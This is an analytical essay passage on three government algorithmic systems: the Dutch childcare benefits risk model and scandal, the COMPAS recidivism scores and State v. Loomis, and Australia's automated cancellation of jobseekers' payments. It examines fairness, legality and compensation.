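The parents in the CAF 11 case came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. The CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) looked for "facilitators" who organised fraud on other people's behalf. It received tips from the police, health inspectors and other parts of the tax authority, for instance that a childminder's hours didn't add up or that someone had logged in to several parents' accounts from one internet address in quick succession. In CAF 11 the team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the benefits office stopped the parents' allowances without first establishing what each of them had done. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families and called their treatment disproportionately harsh.

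People chose these targets by searching government databases, and their searches could be cruder than the model. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020, that staff routinely looked up the nationalities of parents connected to a tip, including the second nationality of Dutch citizens. One tip concerned false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, which investigators had traced to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In January 2014 the office responded by retrieving the records of every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, 6,047 of whom had claimed childcare allowance. The office found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

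The government gave conflicting accounts of whether the model was used in CAF investigations. The tax authority told the regulator that investigators had sometimes looked up risk scores to add to a tip but had never used them to find cases. In December 2021 the finance ministry told parliament that CAF investigations into benefits had not used the model at all. It corrected this four months later, disclosing that scores had gone to a screening team involved in opening those investigations. A high score may therefore have strengthened a suspicion in some cases, but there is no evidence that one started CAF 11.

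The FSV, or Fraude Signalering Voorziening, was a register of suspicions about named people. The 2024 inquiry found that the benefits office did not routinely verify these suspicions, yet it stopped or refused allowances because of them. The entries also spread widely inside and outside the tax authority, so one unfounded suspicion about a person could reach many offices. The register had no legal basis, and some entries contained health or criminal data that the law forbade it to hold.

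### Courts, inquiries and fines

Under the all-or-nothing rule, parents had to repay the full allowance even if they had spent most of it on childcare. The rule was an interpretation of the statute and involved no computer. The Council of State, the highest court for childcare benefit disputes, upheld it for years. The district court in Rotterdam departed from the rule several times, but the Council overturned each of those decisions. Lower-court judges also raised the problem with the Council at an informal meeting. The Council responded only with another judgment that applied the rule without giving further reasons.

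In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the rule. Parliament had not changed the statute, so the inquiry concluded that a milder reading had always been possible. Robodebt's victims often won at tribunals, but the department ignored the rulings. Dutch parents could lose even in an independent court, because the court agreed with the benefits office.

The first parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), on 17 December 2020. It found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, as ministers recalled in *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024). Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a few weeks before a scheduled general election.

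The 2024 inquiry blamed all three branches of government for the scandal. Members of parliament had passed bad laws and then demanded tougher action against fraud. Enforcement teams had financial targets, which gave them a reason to keep looking for fraud whether or not there was any. The Tweede Kamer treated the model as one of several systems that had breached people's rights to privacy and equal treatment.

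The data protection authority had already found that the office did not need the nationality indicator, since a less intrusive method was available, and that treating applicants differently by nationality without an objective justification was discrimination. In December 2021 it fined the finance minister, who answers for the tax authority, €2.75 million over the handling of nationality data. A fine of €3.7 million for the FSV followed in April 2022, and both fines were paid by one part of the state to another.

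### How much of the harm came from the model?

Amnesty International calls the use of the model racial profiling. It argues that treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk means assuming that some nationalities are more prone to fraud. The system then compounded this bias. A self-learning model selected people for checks without its users being able to see how it worked, and harsh recovery rules did the most damage to people on low incomes, many of them from ethnic minorities.

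The claim that the indicator discriminated by race as well as nationality can be disputed, because it raised the score of a Swede living in Amsterdam but not that of a Dutch citizen born in Ghana. The office also said that it had built the model to find errors, not fraud, although the inquiry found that staff confused the two in practice. Neither objection justifies the indicator, because discrimination by nationality was itself unlawful.

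Amnesty was more careful about cause than many people who cite it. It called the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and said it did not attribute all the harm to discrimination. The available figures support that caution. The model selected more than 80,000 people for either benefit, and by January 2024 the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. About 44,000 people have now received compensation, so the model had selected at least an eighth of them. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the figure of 5,500 is older. Even for those people, selection does not prove that the model caused the harm.

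The benefits office tried to measure the model's effect in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). It compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that the office had checked because the allowance was large.

| What happened to the claim | Selected by the model | Selected for a large allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Official telephoned the parent or someone else | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
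| Parent did not fully answer a request for information and received a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Official marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Office entered the parent in the FSV within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Government later recognised the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The office found no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. The numbers of recognised victims were almost identical, which suggests that what happened after selection mattered more than how the office selected a claim.

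But the study compared one harsh procedure with another. The office had also used data prepared for the model to draw up its list of large allowances, and the 2024 inquiry found that this list added to the excessive checking of the same groups. Because the study deliberately took equal numbers of claims that officials had stopped, reduced, left alone and increased, it cannot show whether claims selected by the model were stopped or reduced more often. Two outside professors reviewed the method, but nobody reassessed whether the individual decisions were right.

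Officials reduced or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases that the model selected. This high rate is weak evidence of the model's predictive value, the share of flagged people who did the predicted thing, because officials were applying the strict rules and sometimes cut an allowance over a missing document. When parents in the study's model group challenged a decision, the office granted 46 of 67 challenges. The model learned from the officials' decisions, so it was partly learning to predict which claims they would cut, rightly or wrongly. The 2024 inquiry judged the model ineffective because nobody had properly tested whether its indicators were valid and reliable.

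The records link the model to unequal exposure to checks, delayed payments, unlawful use of nationality and the spread of unreliable scores to other investigators. They do not link it to the size of the repayments, the decision to pursue the CAF 11 parents or the existence of the blacklist. The office used the model only during the year, so the model did not prompt the checks made when the office settled accounts afterwards. If the office had selected claims at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined some families, though fewer of them would have been poor or foreign. With the model but without that rule, the mother in the example would have faced an unfair check and a bill for €38.40.

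### Compensation

In 2020 the cabinet decided to compensate the victims, expecting several thousand. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 had received €30,000 or more. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, gives an eventual total of 44,000. Seven people close to the compensation operation told NRC that at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims. At €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

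The dispute is about whether the benefits office wrote to parents before stopping their allowances, to give them a chance to respond. The government assumed bias whenever it had not. Officials warned from the start that the office had sent many of these letters and had a record of them. Successive state secretaries refused to let the compensation staff use that record, assuming it was incomplete or irrelevant. According to NRC's sources, politicians feared another accusation that the state was treating citizens unfairly. In 2026 government auditors confirmed that the record was accurate.

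The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not establish the number without reassessing every file. A letter shows that the office gave a parent the chance to respond, but it does not prove that the office then treated her fairly. The mother in the example answered her letter and still lost everything. Some of the 20,000 may have been in her position, even though they did not meet the government's test for the compensation they received.

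Australia could identify and refund every Robodebt debt based on income averaging. The Dutch government had no single formula to reverse, because the harm came from thousands of decisions by officials, many of them poorly documented. It had to choose between reviewing each file slowly and making a standard payment that would sometimes go to the wrong person. With the standard payment, the government acknowledged parents it had disbelieved for years. But ministers weakened the scheme's legitimacy when they kept evidence from the staff who ran it.

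People disagree about how far the scandal caused children to be removed from their parents, a loss that money cannot make up for. NL Times lists these removals among the consequences of the repayment demands, and a report in March 2025 attributed thousands of family separations to the scandal. Statistics Netherlands had reached a different result in 2022, when it compared victims with otherwise similar families who were already in difficulty. Child protection measures were more common among victims than in the general population, but no more common than in the comparison group. Because this result is an average, it cannot rule out that debt was the deciding factor in a particular family.

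People whom the model selected have no separate right to compensation. In 2021, Amnesty called for such a right for people selected partly because of their nationality. The finance ministry promised in April 2022 to look into it. In December 2024, more than four years after permanently shutting down the model, the government had still not decided.

### Whether to stop profiling

In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling. By then problems had also emerged with systems other than the childcare model. A court had stopped SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to look for fraud, and Amsterdam had abandoned an attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare claims. In 2025 the government also conceded that the tax authority's Risk Analysis Model had not met privacy and security requirements, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek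 naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025).

The benefits office wants to keep selecting claims by risk. It argues in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* that it receives far too many claims to check them all by hand. In 2024 it was testing a new model for rent allowance, alongside an assessment of the model's effect on human rights. The 2024 inquiry accepted that profiling could work with proper safeguards, provided that the office also checked some claims at random.

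Halting the use of such models would end the unequal checking that this one produced, but it would not stop officials from searching for every Ghanaian claimant after a tip about 150 people. With random checks, officials would spend more of their time on claims with nothing wrong, but they would also find errors among people whom a model would not have flagged. Without that information, an office cannot tell whether a group makes more mistakes or is just checked more often.

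## Can a COMPAS risk score be fairly used in sentencing?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. The American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it, and by 2016 more than 15 states used it. When a sentencing judge receives a score, it informs the sentence but does not set it. Unlike the Dutch officials, who did not know a claim's risk score, the judge sees the score but not how the software calculated it.

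### From questionnaire to presentence report

In *Responses to Study Committee's Questions*, Jackson (2016), an official in Wisconsin's corrections department, described COMPAS to state legislators. She says the standard version has 137 questions in three parts: the official criminal record, an interview, and a form that the person fills in. Topics include past arrests, work, schooling, money, drug use, family and friends, but not race. The software compares the person's answers with those of a norm group, a large set of people who have been through the criminal justice system. It then scores the person from 1 to 10 on each of three risks: arrest for any new crime, arrest for a violent crime, and failure to appear in court. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

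A COMPAS risk score ranks a person against a norm group. An 8 means that the software rates the person's risk higher than that of roughly 70 per cent of the group, not that the person has an 80 per cent chance of arrest. When the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services studied people on probation, about a tenth of them received each score, and the likelihood of rearrest generally rose with the score.

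The score ranks a person against a norm group, so it can change when the group does, even if the person hasn't changed. Wisconsin compared people with a group drawn from six other states until 25 January 2016. It then switched to a group built from 76,776 of its own assessments, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016).

A second set of scales covers "needs", such as drug treatment or job training. In August 2016 a Wisconsin state representative named Goyke, a 33-year-old lawyer with no arrests, took the assessment using an invented cocaine conviction. According to his account, published by the Wisconsin Legislature, he was rated low risk but "Highly Probable" on the criminal personality scale. One person's result can't show whether the assessment is accurate, but this one shocked Goyke even though he had answered every question himself.

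Northpointe built COMPAS to help corrections staff decide where to place people, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. In that setting, a high score brings more supervision but also more help, because Wisconsin reserves most of its programmes for people at medium or high risk. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the tool's developer said he did not design it for sentencing. Judges received COMPAS results because Wisconsin's corrections department attached them to presentence investigation reports, in which a corrections officer describes the defendant's background. A mistaken high score, which might previously have put someone on an unnecessary anger management course, could then also count towards a prison term.

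### The dispute over Broward County

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its article, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), opened with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old arrested after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them. COMPAS rated her high risk and a white man with an armed robbery conviction low risk. Two years later she had no new charges and he was in prison for another crime. Two cases are weak evidence about a tool that has scored hundreds of thousands of people, so the dispute centred on the statistics that the reporters published with the story.

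For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold until trial. The study therefore concerns bail more directly than sentencing. To calculate error rates, they took 7,214 people they could follow for two years, treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and checked who was arrested again.

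| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (share flagged among those with no new arrest) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share not flagged among those with a new arrest) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (share with a new arrest among those flagged) | 63% | 59% |

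ProPublica reported that, among people who were not arrested again, the tool had wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, citing their similar predictive values. ProPublica's own counts support this. The small differences run opposite to the gap in error rates, since Black defendants were somewhat more likely to be arrested again than white defendants with the same label. Among people rated low risk, 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants were arrested again.

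ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same record of later offending. This is weaker evidence of bias, because COMPAS also uses information that the comparison left out, such as drug use and criminal associates.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had correctly applied their two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. They therefore kept too many people who had been rearrested, which inflated the rearrest rates and the predictive values. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the basis for the charge of bias.

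COMPAS does not look like a strong predictor on either side's figures. Given one person who is later rearrested and one who is not, the tool's risk categories rank them correctly about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. New York's study put the figure for its version at 71 per cent. Only a fifth of the tool's predictions of violent crime in Broward came true.

### Why both sides could be right

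ProPublica started from the people with no new arrest and asked how many of them the tool had flagged. Northpointe started from the people whom the tool had flagged and asked how many had a new arrest. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the equation that connects the two answers:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who have a new arrest. FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the predictive value, and FNR is the false negative rate, all as defined in the table above.

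The equation can be derived by counting people. In a group of N people, pN are arrested again, and the tool flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, so the number of incorrect flags is p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who are not arrested again gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people, in the sense that in each group 60 per cent of its flags are correct (PPV = 0.6) and it misses 30 per cent of the people who have a new arrest (FNR = 0.3). The groups differ only in their base rates of new arrest, which are 0.5 and 0.3.

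| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| All people flagged | 583 | 350 |
| Flagged, but no new arrest | 233 | 140 |
| All people with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 233 / 500 = 47% | 140 / 700 = 20% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. This can happen even if the formula doesn't use race. The tool flags more people in the first group, which produces more mistaken flags, and that group has fewer people who won't reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

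Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that does not depend on the cutoff. They considered three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same actual risk in each group, the average score of people who will reoffend should be the same in each group, and the average score of people who will not reoffend should also be the same in each group. All three can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. They can come close to holding only if one of those exceptions is close to true. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including a judge's intuition, although judges usually leave no record from which to calculate their error rates.

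Some gap in false positive rates was unavoidable once COMPAS met Northpointe's standard and the base rates differed, but the mathematics doesn't settle how large a gap is tolerable. To estimate roughly how much the base rates contributed, one can put the white defendants' base rate into the equation and keep the Black defendants' other figures. The false positive rate then falls from 45 per cent to about 27, most of the way to the white defendants' rate of 23. Better prediction would also shrink the gap. If 90 per cent of flags in the example were correct instead of 60, the two false positive rates would be about 8 and 3 per cent.

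A court could equalise the error rates by setting a higher cutoff for the group with the higher base rate. But it would then be treating people with the same score differently because of their race, which raises a separate legal problem. Chouldechova thinks balancing error rates is still desirable for some uses because of how the errors affect people. If being flagged as high risk added a year to a sentence, then among defendants in Broward who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. She nevertheless warns against abandoning such tools, since a large body of research finds them more accurate than professional judgement, and human decisions may be biased too.

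### What a new arrest measures

Both sides treated a new arrest as a new crime. Police never learn of many crimes, and they find more where they look harder. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, and that police arrest 300 of them in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 200 in the other. The measured base rates are then 30 and 20 per cent, although people in both places reoffended at the same rate. A score that fits the arrest records perfectly will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as more dangerous, and checking the score against later arrests will seem to confirm that rating. The Dutch benefits model had a similar fault, because it learned from checks that it had itself prompted.

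This objection is more fundamental than the dispute over error rates because it affects every figure that either side relied on. Northpointe's claim that a score meant the same risk for both races may be true for arrests but not for crimes. ProPublica's false positives may include people who reoffended without being arrested. Nobody can say how large the distortion is without a measure of offending that doesn't depend on arrests. It is probably greatest for offences such as drug possession, which police discover mainly by searching people, and smaller for violent crimes that victims report. But ProPublica also found a gap in false positives for violent crime, where the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants twice as often as white defendants.

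### State v. Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The prosecutor cited the scores, although the report also included the corrections department's warning that they were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

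In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court on three grounds that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure.

Loomis first argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treated the calculation as a trade secret. He relied on a 1977 case in which a Florida judge had based a death sentence partly on a confidential report that the defence never saw. The court replied that Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including 12 earlier arrests, so he could correct any errors and argue that other facts made the score misleading. This only partly answers his objection, because confirming the 12 arrests would not tell him how much they raised his score or whether the software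 weighted them sensibly. The court did not have firm evidence that the weights were sensible either. Studies of COMPAS in other states had reached conflicting conclusions, and Wisconsin had not finished its own.

Loomis also complained that the judge had sentenced him using data about other people. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score had determined the sentence. But it thought that a judge who considered the score along with other factors had more information to fit the sentence to the individual.

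Loomis's third complaint was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that this made the tool more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his being a man. The two sides disagreed about how the software used gender. The state said that it compared men with men and women with women, as Wisconsin's new norm groups do. If the state was right, gender probably lowered Loomis's score, since men as a group reoffend more. But under that method a woman's 8 represents a lower risk than a man's 8, and a judge who does not know this will overestimate the danger from the woman.

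All the justices upheld the sentence. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged it if nobody had mentioned the score. The case therefore did not involve a sentence that COMPAS had changed. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and the federal government filed a brief on whether it should (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). The Court declined in 2017, which left the ruling binding only in Wisconsin.

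### Limits and warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges may use a score to help divert low-risk people from prison, set the conditions of probation, and assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, as long as the score is not the deciding factor. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

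These rules are hard to apply together. When a defendant will get either probation or prison, a judge who finds that supervision in the community would be unsafe has in effect chosen prison. Loomis's judge cited the score in ruling out probation, and the court approved. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rules in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An outsider would struggle to tell from a transcript which a judge had done.

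The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the developer has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors and calculates scores;
- scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular updating;
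- the developer intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

The warning about a national sample was out of date for new assessments, because the corrections department had switched to Wisconsin norm groups six months before the ruling. The court did say that the warnings should change as new information appeared. The department was still working on its validation study in August 2016.

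*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights. An unsigned 2017 comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review* argues that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because they don't indicate how strong the criticisms are and most judges cannot assess such a tool themselves.

A judge who reads the warning about race before sentencing a Black defendant with a score of 8 might decide to treat the 8 as a 6. In Broward, that would have underestimated the risk of rearrest, because Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. But the 6 might still have been a more accurate measure of the risk of crime, if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. The warning doesn't help the judge decide whether to adjust the score, and nobody in the courtroom can inspect the calculation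 to see which answers produced the 8.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe, the developer, had offered to file a brief explaining the tool, but the court refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to state on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any tool they consider. An appeal court would then at least have something to review, but a judge can't explain the weaknesses of a formula that Northpointe will not disclose.

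### What secrecy buys

A trade-secret formula might be worth tolerating if it predicted much better than a public one. But Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of Broward County defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. Majority votes within groups of 20 were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS on the same cases, and showed a similar racial gap in false positives. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

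A 2020 replication by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues gives reason to be cautious about the popular conclusion that algorithms are no better than amateurs. Under similar conditions, they got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid, but algorithms beat people on three other sets of cases, especially when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback. Dressel and Farid's finding about the simple formula is more directly relevant to secrecy. If two facts that a defendant can check predict as well as a 137-item questionnaire, a court loses little accuracy by insisting on a formula that everyone can read.

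A 2019 Idaho law requires developers to open risk assessment tools used before trial to public inspection and stops them from invoking trade secrets against a defendant who wants to examine one. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that Kentucky required judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment, while Louisiana allowed some courts to use one. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so a score built largely on criminal records and read by a judge could fall outside it.

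COMPAS remains in routine use. Wisconsin staff completed 32,377 assessments in the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections (2020). The department's report for fiscal year 2025 still describes using the tool from intake onwards to choose people's programmes and level of supervision. Other states also still use risk assessment. In October 2025 the Nebraska Department of Correctional Services (2025) published a study of its use in the state, from presentence investigation to parole. Most of these uses are closer to what Northpointe designed COMPAS for than its use in sentencing Eric Loomis was.

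### Punishment for what a group tends to do

Even if a tool had equal error rates and predictive values across groups, and the arrest data were sound, it would still be open to question whether a judge may give someone a longer sentence because of the score. In Broward, 39 per cent of the people COMPAS flagged had no new arrest within two years. If a judge added a year to the sentences of 100 such people, about 39 would serve it even though, as far as anyone knows, they would not have committed a crime in those two years. Fairness statistics cannot justify that year to them, because these statistics only compare how often such mistakes happen in different groups.

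Northpointe's own guide states that risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department compares the method to the one insurers use. An insurer charges young drivers more because they have more accidents as a group, and a careful 19-year-old pays the higher price without anyone thinking worse of him. A prison sentence is different because it assigns blame for something a person has done. If part of the sentence is based on what people like him tend to do, he is being blamed for other people's conduct.

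Defenders of risk scores can reply that judges have always generalised. A judge who sees 12 arrests and expects another is also relying on what other people with long records have done, but without data. This is a good reply for criminal records, which at least reflect the defendant's own conduct, but a weaker one for facts that are not his fault. The corrections department acknowledges that someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. In Broward, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, even with similar criminal histories. Yet courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less to blame for what they do. When the formula is secret, a judge cannot tell how much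 of a score comes from the defendant's age, and may cancel out that leniency without realising it.

One compromise is to let blame set the upper limit of a sentence and to consider risk only within that limit. John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, whom the Wisconsin court quoted, hold that risk should never lead to more time than a person morally deserves. The statutory maximum is a poor substitute for that limit. Loomis faced up to 17 and a half years for his two offences, so a score could add a lot to a sentence without exceeding the maximum. The compromise protects a defendant only if the judge first decides what sentence the defendant deserves without looking at the score, and then uses the score, if at all, to reduce that sentence.

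Even then, in the example with two groups of 1,000, harmless people in the first group would get reductions much less often than those in the second. The tool leaves only 53 per cent of them unflagged, compared with 80 per cent in the second group. Nobody would serve more than they deserved, so whether this is unjust depends on whether a person has a claim to a reduction that others receive, which is a question about punishment that cannot be settled with data on COMPAS.

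The issue is clearest with gender, since men do reoffend more than women. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, although the state had statistics about young men's drinking. Loomis cited the case to show that an accurate generalisation can still be unconstitutional. But that ruling rested on the right to equal protection, and Loomis had argued only due process, so the Wisconsin court did not decide the point.

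## Is it enough that a law authorises the system?

The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores, but most of the objections to the tool remained. Robodebt never had even that much legal support. Two later Australian systems did, but both still had problems. The software that penalised jobseekers broke the law because Parliament had changed one word of a statute and nobody updated the program. The rules for the tool that sets funding for older people's home care stop assessors from correcting results they think are wrong.

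### From "must" to "may"

Since 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people on unemployment payments who miss compulsory tasks, such as attending appointments and job interviews or submitting a minimum number of job applications. Outsourced employment companies, called providers, set most people's tasks and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. After five demerits and two checks on whether they can manage the tasks, people enter the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs them one week's payment, and the second costs them two weeks'. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they have to reapply and go four weeks without money.

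Services Australia, which ran Robodebt under an earlier name, decides on these penalties. Until April 2022, the law stated that an official who found that someone had failed persistently without a reasonable excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament changed this to "may". The government explained that a penalty might have no practical effect or be the wrong response, for example when someone misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. Officials now had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancelling the payment was appropriate.

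The software allowed for only the first question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the system immediately cancelled the payment once an official rejected an excuse and recorded the failure. Officials did not consider the second question either. The Ombudsman found in August 2025 that these cancellations were unlawful.

The computer had authority to decide, because another section of the same Act lets the head of the employment department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Act treats those decisions as the department head's own. But this general power does not remove the steps the law requires for a particular decision.

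The department had drafted the amendment believing it would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how much of the process was automated. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant, and later said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". In April 2021, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do. The department answered that it intended no change to processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

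Testing did not reveal the fault because the department checked the software against its own business rules, and it had no evidence that it had checked those rules against the statute. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received their draft advice in March 2024 but did not stop the cancellations until 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman wrote that, by waiting, the department passed the risk of its error to jobseekers.

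### Who lost a payment, and who was repaid

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), examined what had happened to the people affected. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of them but averaged 16 per cent of people using the employment service over most of the same period. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. The program applied the same rule to everyone who reached the third penalty, so the disparity must have arisen earlier, in who collected demerits and whose excuses officials accepted. The missing question was the last chance to consider those circumstances.

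Some evidence suggests that asking people would have made a difference. At an earlier stage, Services Australia interviews people to check whether they can meet their obligations. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of its findings that someone could not were based on information the person had only just disclosed. Those interviews concerned a different decision, but they suggest that officials could learn little from the records alone.

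A separate fault affected many more people. Someone whose payment is suspended has four weeks after being notified to "reconnect", by doing what is required or giving a valid reason. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the fault to a software change in December 2020. The system used the wrong dates for the four weeks and did not send notices as intended. The department learned of the fault in September 2024 and paused these cancellations too. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) quotes Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, which gives a much larger estimate of the number of illegal cancellations.

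| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 964 people | Those who lost a payment for persistent failures between April 2022 and July 2024, without anyone considering the second question |
| 985 cancellations | The decisions affecting those 964 people, some of whom lost a payment more than once |
| 45 people | Those who lost a payment under the reconnection rule after the July 2024 pause |
| About 1,165 people | Those kept too long in the Penalty Zone by an earlier error, which the department's IT staff identified in 2020 |
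| More than 80,000 cancellations | One year's total, before the pause, under the rules that returned in October 2026 |
| About 310,000 people | Economic Justice Australia's estimate of people whose payments were cancelled illegally |

The 964 and the 310,000 count different things. The 964 comes from a review of every decision under one section of the Act. The 310,000 is an advocacy group's estimate and reflects the wider problem with reconnection cancellations. Some of those people might have lost their payments even if the system had used the right dates.

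The department relied on a similar argument when deciding which of the 964 people to compensate. It repaid only those it believed would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445, or roughly four weeks' income support. The others had to supply more information or accept the decision.

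The rationale for this approach is that compensation normally restores what a person lost because of the mistake. But nobody can reliably work out what an official would have decided if one had exercised the discretion, and the department put the burden of that uncertainty on the jobseekers. Its first letter did not tell people when it had cancelled their payment. The Ombudsman said the process was neither fair nor reasonable, because people had to find evidence from up to three years earlier to correct the government's own error. People had faced the same demand when Robodebt raised debts against them.

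### Penalties return before the safeguards

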